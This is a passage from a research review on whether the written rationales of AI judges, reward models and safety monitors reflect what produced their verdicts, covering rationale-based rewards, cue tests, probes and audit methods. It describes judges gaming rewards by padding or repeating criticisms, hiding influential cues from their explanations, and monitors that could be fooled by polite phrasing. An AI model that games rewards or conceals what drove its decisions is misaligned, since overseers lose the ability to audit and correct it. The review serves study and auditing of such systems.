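Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, express this as a formula. Let x be the request and the two answers, r the rationale, v the verdict and v* the correct verdict. The judge produces a particular rationale and verdict with probability π(r, v | x). Its expected reward is the total probability of all the judgments that end in v*:

expected reward = the sum of π(r, v* | x) over all rationales r = π(v* | x)

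Under outcome supervision, which rewards a judge only for its verdict, the expected reward depends only on the probability that the verdict is correct. Suppose three judges each choose the better answer 90% of the time. One points out an arithmetic error in the worse answer, another praises the layout of the better answer, and the third writes the same sentence every time. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, all three have an expected reward of 0.9, so outcome supervision doesn't favour any of them.

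Training on verdicts alone can still shape the rationales indirectly. The judge writes its reasons before its verdict, so if the verdict depends on them, training rewards reasons that tend to lead to the right verdict. This effect is strong in mathematics, because faulty working rarely produces the right number. It is weaker for a judge that chooses between two answers, because the judge can be right half the time by guessing.

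Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models give a correct answer with flawed reasoning. On a set of maths problems, models almost never combined a correct answer with invalid working. On pairs of answers that people had compared, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a judge describes two answers about the French Revolution as factually correct and prefers the better-structured one. The human reviewer preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

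The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, as measured by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, this method was right 92% of the time. When they instead asked the same model whether each critique was correct, it was right 73% of the time.

### The same choice for different reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose a measure called rationale consistency, which is the share of human reviewers' reasons that a judge also gives. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, calculated it from 1,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences:

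1. GPT-5 splits the human explanations into separate points and drops vague remarks. Each comparison has three to seven points.
2. The judge lists five reasons, with the most important first, and gives its verdict.
3. Another model matches the two lists. It pairs each human reason with at most one of the judge's reasons and scores the match from 0 to 1. A reason that is too vague to locate the problem scores 0.
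4. The total score for a comparison is divided by its number of human reasons. The average over all comparisons is the judge's rationale consistency.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips. The ads had to convey the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, within a limit of 100, which the reviewers took to mean 100 characters. The reviewers preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini.

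| Human reason | Given by o3 | Given by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names Tips, but B does | yes | no |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | no | no |
| A exceeds 100 characters, but B doesn't | yes | no |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | yes | no |
| Reasons matched | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Instead, o3-mini praised B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading stating that the advertisements were under 100 characters. The heading was accurate, but if o3-mini really relied on it, another answer could win by falsely claiming to meet a limit. The verdict on this pair can't reveal that weakness, just as testing a monitor on a profane request for harm can't reveal that it misses polite ones.

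Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 then-recent models. Models with more accurate verdicts generally had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdict accuracy, but its rationale consistency was well below Pro's. Even the best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

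The choice of matching model made little difference to these scores. The judges also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons reviewed by different people (rank correlation 0.85). However, a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are wrong, because a judge gets no credit for noticing a real fault that the reviewers didn't mention. And if the reviewers gave seven reasons, a judge limited to five can't score above 5/7.

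The paper calls a correct label with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini was doing this.

### Rewarding the reasons too

To improve the reasons, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges with a reward that multiplies two scores:

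reward = rationale score × outcome score

The outcome score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. The rationale score is average precision, a measure from information retrieval that gives more credit when the reasons that match human ones are near the top of the judge's list. At each matching reason, it takes the share of reasons up to that point that match, then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and only the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If only the first and second match, it is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

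The researchers trained other judges in the same way but rewarded only the verdict. The table shows how rationale consistency changed.

| Training | HelpSteer3 comparisons | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Outcome supervision made the judge's reasons less like human ones, even though it achieved almost the same outcome reward as rationale supervision. Rationale supervision raised consistency by 12 percentage points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by less than 2 points on creative writing.

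The content of the reasons also changed. Before training, the judge praised one answer without comparing it with the other in 18% of its reasons. The share rose to 62% after training on verdicts alone and fell to 0.05% when the reward included reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the judge stopped checking details because easier cues earned almost the same reward.

Part of the fall in consistency may come from phrasing. In one published example, human reviewers fault an answer for leaving out a section. The judge trained on verdicts alone credits the other answer with "all required sections", and the matching model counts this as a miss. But that judge also overlooks a more basic mistake, which is that the answer calls the video game *Streets of Rage* "streets of anger".

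Rewarding reasons also improved the verdicts. The larger of the two judges, with 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench when trained this way and 84.9% when trained on verdicts alone. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and resists attractive style. On JudgeBench, which contains harder questions of knowledge and reasoning, rewarding reasons raised the score from 75.7% to 82.0%. The gain doesn't show that the judge now reaches its verdicts through the reasons it writes, because the human explanations also gave it more information in training than labels alone.

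In another test, the researchers rewarded only the judge's reasons, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. This matters to auditors because it shows that a judge can learn to write reasons that people approve of without learning to base its verdicts on them.

Judges can game rewards for reasons in other ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues first rewarded judges for the share of human criticisms they mentioned, and the judges learned to list far too many criticisms. A measure that also penalised irrelevant criticisms worked better, but late in training the judges began to repeat the same criticism many times. The researchers then instructed the model comparing the critiques to check for repetition first.

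### Checking reasons against a reference

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter reward. A judgment earns 1 if its verdict is correct and its rationale identifies the decisive reasons in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. The paper's main measure is spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale does not identify those reasons.

Training a judge on verdicts alone, or outcome supervision, usually makes its reasons worse. Across two model sizes and three test sets, it increased spurious correctness in five of six cases and slightly reduced it in the other. On HelpSteer3, for example, it raised the verdict accuracy of a judge with 14 billion parameters from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. With R-Align's reward, accuracy was 76.3% and spurious correctness was 29.2%.

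Lai and colleagues also tested whether the quality of a judge's reasons affects the model it is used to train. They compared two judges with almost equal verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B at 74.7% and Qwen3-14B at 74.1%. Spurious correctness was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. They then used each judge to train the same chat model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the chat model became much worse when trained with RRM-32B and improved when trained with Qwen3-14B.

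A likely explanation is that a model in training drifts towards whatever its judge rewards. If the judge relies on superficial cues, the model will produce more of them, including in combinations that the judge's own test set never contained. Across the judges in the study, the chat model's later performance had a correlation of 0.947 with the share of HelpSteer3 judgments that had both a correct verdict and a matching rationale, compared with 0.366 for verdict accuracy alone. These figures come from a few judges, many of them closely related, so they may not hold more widely.

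Most of the reference explanations are post-hoc rationales, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote them after being given the ground-truth label and asked to justify it. If neither answer was materially better, Gemini was told to justify the label with minor factors such as tone or formatting. The judge could therefore learn to imitate plausible defences of wrong or arbitrary labels.

Gemini 3 Pro also graded the judges' rationales in the tests, and it had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models when it acted as a judge. This may be partly because it rates explanations like its own more highly. But the researchers compared its grading with human grading on 53 cases and found close agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90.

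### Checking reasons without a reference

Sun and colleagues avoid reference explanations altogether. A rationale can differ from a reference and still be valid, or resemble one and contain false claims. Their method, DeCert, treats each rationale as an argument for the verdict and uses other language models to check it. The check applies a fixed list of criteria, each with a weight. For science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Each rationale receives three scores between 0 and 1:

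- **Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on, and each criterion scores no higher than its weakest claim.
- **Coverage** measures whether the rationale deals with the differences that matter. A separate model lists up to six of these after reading the question and both answers, without seeing the rationale or the verdict. The score is the share that the rationale addresses, weighted by importance and reduced for unsound claims.
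- **Decision support** measures whether the verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict. It assumes that every criterion the rationale leaves open counts against the verdict.

For example, suppose a rationale for A establishes that A is better on correctness and on following instructions, but leaves completeness and clarity open. The established criteria contribute 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 in favour of A. In the worst case, the open ones contribute 0.35 against A, so the margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, which DeCert converts to a score of (1 + 0.30)/2 = 0.65. If the rationale had established only correctness, the margin would be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the score would be 0.40.

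The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a rationale that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while Answer B gives about five minutes because of a unit conversion error. Two rationales support A, but only the first identifies the error. The second calls five minutes "factually correct", and its case for A rests mainly on presentation.

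| Score | Rationale that finds the mistake | Rationale that accepts the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Decision support | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Outcome supervision would give both rationales the same reward. DeCert turns them into a training pair that teaches the judge to prefer the first. The researchers collected eight judgments of each comparison. If some verdicts were wrong, they paired the best judgment with the worst. If all eight were correct, they paired the best rationale with the worst, provided the scores were far enough apart. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from comparisons where all eight verdicts were correct.

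DeCert outperformed outcome-only training on data from the same source in tests with two 8-billion-parameter base models. On RM-Bench, the Llama judge's accuracy was 67.0% with DeCert and 63.3% with outcome-only training, while the Qwen judge's was 76.2% and 73.5%. On JudgeBench, where a judge had to choose the right answer in both possible orders, the scores were 42.6% and 39.1% for Llama and 52.0% and 48.3% for Qwen. Much of the Llama judge's improvement came from adding the pairs in which both verdicts were correct. Those pairs also gave it more examples to train on, so better reasons may not explain the entire gain.

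The three scores detect different problems. When the researchers replaced true evidence with invented details, soundness fell noticeably in 90.5% of cases. When they reversed the verdict but kept the reasons, soundness fell in only 1% of cases, while decision support fell in 95.5%. The decision support score could therefore catch a judge that contradicts its own rationale, like the one the Qwen group had rewarded only for reasons. Missing issues were harder to detect. The overall score fell in 67.4% of cases when the researchers removed important reasons, but it also fell in 16.5% to 20.5% of cases after edits that should have been harmless.

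The coverage score depends on the quality of the list of important differences. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote these lists, found 29% of the issues that people had identified in 500 comparisons. A rationale could therefore lose marks for raising an issue missing from the list, or gain them for repeating a mistake in it.

DeCert made rationales more like human ones, although it used no human explanations in training. On the Qwen group's HelpSteer3 benchmark, average precision rose from 0.206 to 0.262 after training. This suggests the judge learned more than how to satisfy DeCert's own scoring models.

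### Did the reasons produce the verdict?

All these methods assess the content of a rationale by comparing it with human reasons, a reference or the answers under review. They don't test whether the rationale led to the verdict. The monitor that follows "A and B" but explains every alarm with "This message asks for harmful instructions" could therefore get a perfect score on every measure, because its explanation supports the verdict and matches the reason a human reviewer would give.

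Rewarding human-like reasons could make such a monitor harder to audit. If it had been citing profanity as a reason, training would discourage it from doing so, because no reviewer gives that reason. But the reward for reasons wouldn't directly penalise the monitor for basing its verdicts on profanity. Training would penalise that only when it led to wrong verdicts, which would happen only if the training data included polite requests for harm.

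Sun and colleagues come closer to a causal test. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 comparisons to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed accordingly. The Llama judge updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before DeCert training and 88.9% afterwards. The rationale therefore depends on what the answers contain. But the answers could affect the rationale and the verdict separately, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests don't show how the model decides.

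A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's chain of thought at each successive token and make the model answer immediately. At each point, they compare the probability of the model's eventual answer with the probability of that answer after the full chain of thought. The average difference is their measure of the reasoning's causal importance. It is close to zero if the model was already as likely to give that answer before it wrote any reasoning.

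Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of the reasoning to the answer fell on 19 of them. On 18, it ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason. They also measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Where both scores were very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. On the remaining tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by 18 percentage points on average.

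Rewarding causal importance as well increased causal importance without reducing accuracy. Training first on a few worked explanations also helped. The experiments used small models solving puzzles, and the researchers favoured tasks with more than two possible answers. A judge that only chooses between A and B may be even more able to decide without its written reasons, but these experiments didn't test that.

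A model that settles on a verdict early can still be influenced by reasons someone else supplies. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studies a fact-checking model that doesn't have to write from left to right. It settles on a verdict within the first few steps and then fills in the justification. When the researchers gave it high-quality justifications written by people, its accuracy reached 97.1%, and corrupted justifications made its verdicts much worse. So a model's response to supplied reasons shows that it can use them, but not that its own reasons produced its original verdict.

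Cutting off a monitor's reasoning shows whether the written text affects its verdict, but not whether the text includes everything that does. For example, the verdict could depend both on the monitor's written statement that a message asks for harm and on profanity that the statement leaves out. To find that hidden influence, an auditor has to change the profanity itself, as in a cue test.

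## Do a judge's written reasons show what produced its verdict?

A cue test changes only one irrelevant detail of a case, then measures how often the verdict shifts and how often the rationale mentions the detail. If adding profanity to a request changes the example monitor's verdict and neither rationale mentions the profanity, the rationales have left out something that affected the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran cue tests on six judges. Under each condition, the judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair in the prompt, the researchers added an invented label for each text, such as a date of 2025 for one answer and 1950 for the other. They then swapped the labels and asked again.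 Other labels gave the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, or whether a person or a language model had written the text.

The verdict shift is the difference in how often a judge picks the first text under the two labellings. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a smaller forerunner with two judges, gives the underlying rates for GPT-4o. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and in 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 points. Neither judge in that study mentioned a label in any rationale.

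The larger study found more variety. The table shows some of its results.

| Judge | Material | Label | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | factual answers | date | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | factual answers | date | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | stories | date | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | stories | date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | stories | author's education | 74 | 13% |
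| Qwen3-235B | factual answers | author's ethnicity | 3 | 46% |

The date influenced GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B about equally on factual answers, but only Qwen3-235B ever mentioned it. On stories, the date influenced Qwen3-235B almost as much, but Qwen3-235B rarely mentioned it. A judge that discloses a cue on one kind of material therefore may not disclose it on another. Across all judges and labels, the average shift was about 18 points on factual answers, with an average mention rate of 10%, and 23 points on stories, with an average mention rate of 2%.

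A judge can be right to prefer newer answers, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But if it prefers an answer because it is newer, its rationale should give the date as a reason.

The prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so all of these rationales were post-hoc. The results don't show whether a judge that reasons first would be more open about its reasons.

### What silence and mention can prove

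None of GPT-4o's rationales mentioned the date, even for pairs where the date changed its verdict. The rationales for those pairs were therefore incomplete, although they may have described real differences between the answers and may still be useful.

Qwen3-235B's 57% is harder to interpret because it covers all rationales, not just those for verdicts that changed. Labelling 100 pairs twice produced 200 rationales, about 86 of which didn't mention the date. A shift of 32 points could come from as few as 32 pairs, or 64 rationales, so in principle Qwen3-235B could have mentioned the date only where it didn't change the verdict.

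The reported shift is only the minimum proportion of verdicts that changed. Marioriyad and colleagues describe it as the full proportion, but they calculate a net difference, so if ten verdicts move towards the newer answer and ten towards the older one, the shift is zero. The small shift for ethnicity therefore shows that Qwen3-235B had no consistent preference, but the label may still have affected individual verdicts. Still, the judge mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales with little sign that it mattered. A judge might mention a label just because it appears in the prompt, or to dismiss it.

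*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how often two chat models acknowledged biasing details in maths problems. It cautions that acknowledgement is a surface pattern, which doesn't show that the written reasoning drove the answer or that the model would answer differently without the detail. Keyword searches can also overcount mentions. In a sample of 50 responses, one agreed with human labels on 45 and wrongly found a mention in the other five.

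A rationale can also mention a cue without disclosing that the model followed it. A model might write that a user is a sceptic, then argue the sceptical side as if on its merits. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only chains of thought that recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. The study tested 15 open-weight reasoning models on questions with two defensible sides, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The prompt revealed the user's leanings through either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, placed either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

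All 15 models recorded such decisions less often when the preference came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it from raw material. Among answers that followed the preference, the gap in recording rates between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. These models were answering questions rather than judging, but an overseer that inspects an agent's work also gets much of its information from files, logs and messages, so the cues it finds there may be the least likely to appear in its chain of thought.

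Cue tests may also make rationales look more open than they are in ordinary use. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites an experiment by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. In the paper's own test, which used realistic details, including demographic ones, a model trained by reinforcement learning had as many unmentioned biases as one trained to imitate examples. The suggested explanation is that a model can easily recognise and name an explicit hint, while a natural bias is part of what it has learned. Frequent mentions of planted labels are therefore little evidence that a judge would also mention subtler influences, although it is a bad sign if the judge never mentions a planted label.

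### Tests of newer judges

Developers have released much stronger judges since Marioriyad and colleagues' study. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also measured verdict shift better, by sending every original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the cue. This corrects for chance variation, and changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

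Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 models, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. But the newer models reacted no less than the older ones to an emotional tone or an invented citation. All five models also chose the better answer less often when the researchers padded it with extra text. Some of these reactions may be sensible, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear and a judge may be right to distrust a made-up source. Lukassen and colleagues measured only the verdicts, so their results don't show whether the newer models' explanations mention these cues.

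In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a judge directly whether a cue had influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 chose between a plain correct answer and a false one with invented citations and academic jargon, and was right in 78.8% of 500 cases. When the researchers had the model examine each verdict for bias towards false authority and decide again, it corrected only 28 of its 106 errors. The model typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still described the verdict as unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. When warned about false authority before its first decision, the model got 62 of those 106 cases right.

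The review step gave the model its earlier choice but not the reasoning behind it, so the model had little basis for explaining why it had erred. Presenting the choice as another model's verdict changed the accuracy of the second decision by at most 0.8 percentage points on any of seven biases. The self-examination therefore worked much like an outside review of the verdict, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as a report of what happened inside the judge.

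Judges can reveal more when they leave a record of their work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models as judges of software agents and web searches. The judges could read the agent's full record, run code and query databases. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. On some combinations of judge and dataset, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

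A panel of three models compared each overturned verdict with the same judge's record from a run without the note, and sorted the failures into three types:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigated as before, stated the correct conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invented evidence or an extra requirement to justify the reversal.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge searched less and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

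Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's failures and 75% of Opus's. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 database rows had transferred safely, but then failed the agent in deference to the expert. An auditor reading such a record can see that the evidence and the verdict don't match. The rationales in the label experiments contained no such clue, because the judges justified their choices with plausible qualities of the chosen text.

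When a judge invents a requirement, the problem is harder to spot because the rationale fits the verdict. The panel had both the record without the note and the correct answer, but an auditor of a deployed judge may have neither.

### Fixing the evidence before the choice

If judges select reasons to suit a verdict, one remedy is to make them write down their evidence before they can choose. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried this with five small judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judges compared two summaries of the same document, with labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to an older extraction program. There were five conditions:

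- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **Truth:** the judge sees the correct labels.
- **Flip:** the judge sees the labels the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** the judge sees an official-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge chooses with the labels the wrong way round, then sees the correct ones and may revise its choice.

In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries, so they differed little. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively.

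The researchers first looked at pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. They report distances of 0.75 to 0.81, which suggests the judges largely rewrote their reasons even when the verdict stayed the same.

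The size of this drift is doubtful. Under the paper's formula, (1 − cosine similarity)/2, a distance of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5. The two embeddings would have to point in largely opposite directions, which would be surprising for two defences of the same choice between the same summaries. In a separate test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, and the distance for judges that gave a direct verdict was only 0.14 to 0.18. The rationales seem to change while the verdict stays the same, but probably by less than the main figure implies. A change in wording also doesn't show that the label caused either verdict.

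Tapwal and colleagues then compared three ways of judging summaries. In the first, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it is told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge takes notes on these four criteria and quotes the passages that support its notes. It can't change the notes afterwards, and it has to score the summaries from the notes alone before it ranks them.

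| Way of judging | Verdicts revised after the correct labels appear | Ties without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 76–85% | 0% |
| Four criteria | 76–82% | 71–84% |
| Evidence fixed first | 5–22% | 82–94% |

The effect was strong in Gemma-2-9B. When it gave direct verdicts without labels, it chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 pairs. It chose that summary in all 1,000 when a label attributed the summary to a language model. When its evidence was fixed before the verdict, it rated 937 pairs as ties without labels and 925 with them.

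Part of the improvement comes from these ties. The direct judges never called a tie, although their prompt allowed it, so they had to base their choice on something, and the label was available. Ties can't explain the whole improvement, because the judges that used four criteria also called many ties without labels but still revised most of their verdicts. The judge also sees the labels while it takes notes, so it could select evidence to suit a label. Fixing the notes only stops it from rewriting that evidence later.

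Brown and colleagues found that a weaker requirement did little to help a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they told it to work out the criteria for success itself and cite specific evidence for each one, the false note overturned 16% of its correct verdicts, compared with 18% before. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews reduced this to 5%, but the note also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. Sonnet's main failure was to find the right evidence and then overrule it, so asking for more evidence didn't address the problem.

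### Does the verdict come first?

Even when a judge reasons before it answers, its verdict could already be fixed at the start. Na argues that this happens in safety guards. In the comparison described earlier, training the same Llama model to reason first barely changed its F1 score, which was about 81.4 either way.

Na's three-label guard, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and reads the whole text in a single pass. It scored 82.90. GuardReasoner, a published guard that writes out its reasoning, scored 82.05 with about 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. The result shows that a small guard can do without written reasoning, but it doesn't show that leaving out the reasoning caused the higher score, because LeanGuard's underlying model is also newer and has a different design. When Na set the guards to raise false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of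 harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank uncertain cases poorly.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation the reasoning guard does. The estimate counts a full pass over the input for each of the hundred or so reasoning tokens. Language models normally store their earlier calculations and process only the new token, so the actual difference in computation would usually be smaller. The reasoning guard still has to take about a hundred steps one after another, and that delay matters for a robot or a busy chat service.

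Equal accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning guard ignores its reasons, so Na ran two further tests on it.

In the first, Na trained a probe on the guard's internal state when it gives its verdict, then applied the probe to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard fixes its verdict before it writes the reasoning. But the earliest reading comes from a token within the reasoning, by which point the guard may already have written something important. The average could also have stayed the same because confidence rose in some cases and fell in others.

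In the second test, Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for the same input and took the majority verdict. This changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. The exact wording of the reasoning therefore rarely matters, but the verdict may still depend on what the different versions have in common. Suppose a guard would pass a coded request if it answered without reasoning, but decodes and flags it every time it reasons. Resampling its reasoning would never change the verdict, even though the verdict depends entirely on that reasoning. To test for this dependence, Na would have to compare the verdict the guard gives after reasoning with the one it gives without reasoning.

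### What the information argument leaves out

Na also offers an argument from information theory. Let X be the input, Y its true label and R the guard's reasoning. The guard produces R from X without seeing Y. Once X is known, R therefore carries no further information about Y:

I(Y; R | X) = 0

I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another, here when X is already known. The equation is correct, but it also holds for a student's written working. The numbers in 347 × 86 determine the product, so the working adds no information about it, yet most people can't find the product without the working. Na acknowledges this, calls the argument weak, and relies on the two tests to show that guards don't benefit in this way.

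The equation also concerns the true label, Y, rather than the guard's own verdict, V. Reasoning that adds no information about the true label can still determine the verdict. For example, given a borderline message about poisons, a guard might write half the time that the user is planning a crime and half the time that the user is writing a novel, then always give the matching verdict. Which sentence it writes is unrelated to the true label, so I(Y; R | X) is zero. But the sentence determines the verdict, so I(V; R | X) is one bit, the maximum for a yes/no verdict.

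### Removing the reasons and replacing them

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested how well a probe could predict a model's final answer from its internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of two-option question. The table shows the results as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

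| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 |

Prediction was worst on the logic task, where reasoning generally helped the most. For example, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. So whether the answer comes before the reasoning depends on the task as well as the model. Many safety decisions may resemble the questions about acceptable behaviour, which models can answer with little reasoning. A request hidden in code, or a policy with several exceptions, may be more like the logic task.

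Cox and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with faulty reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer changed many more. On the anachronisms task, it changed more than half of the answers in every model, although the probe could predict these answers almost perfectly in advance. Like the fact-checking model described earlier, these models could form an answer early and still change it when someone else supplied the reasons.

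The researchers also pushed the models' internal states towards the opposite answer while the models were reasoning. This often reversed the answer, in most cases far more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. Some models then made up facts to fit the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The researchers knew their push had caused the reversal, and the written reasons gave a different explanation. But they kept pushing while the model wrote, so an invented fact could also have helped to produce the answer that followed it.

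Another comparison suggests that writing out reasons may help a judge resist a majority's opinion. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that most people preferred the worse answer. Qwen3.8-27B, which explained itself before choosing, changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance. Two models built on it, which return only a probability for each option, changed 26 and 27 in 100. But those two models also differed in training and request format, so the comparison can't show whether the explanation caused the difference.

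An auditor can test more directly whether a cue affects the verdict through the written reasons if the overseer reasons first and the auditor can insert text before the verdict. Suppose the example monitor flags a profane request for harm but passes the polite version. The auditor submits the polite request with the reasons the monitor wrote for the profane one. If the monitor now flags the request, the profanity can affect the verdict through the reasons. If it still passes the request, the profanity must have affected the original verdict at least partly by another route, even if the reasons mention it. This test is impossible with a post-hoc rationale, so the auditor can then learn what mattered only by changing the message.

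## Do written reasons help an auditor?

A rationale can help an auditor even if it doesn't faithfully report why the monitor flagged a message. An auditor who reads "This message asks for harmful instructions" can check whether the message does ask for them. A faithful rationale may still be of no use, for instance because the auditor can't follow it.

Researchers disagree about how much an explanation's usefulness depends on its faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), a study from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes a reader only needs to be able to tell from a model's output what the model is doing. Each view makes sense for a different use. An auditor can check a single verdict using any true and relevant remark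 about the message, but needs reasons that match the monitor's rule to predict how it will treat the next message.

### Predicting related answers

That second use suggests a test. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

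Each model answered questions with two possible answers and explained its choices. Most questions gave a short profile and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. Five language models then predicted how each model would answer a question about a similar profile, once from the original question and answer alone and once with the explanation as well. The 7,000 pairs of original and similar profiles came from seven real datasets, and the profiles in each pair differed in at most two features.

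The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

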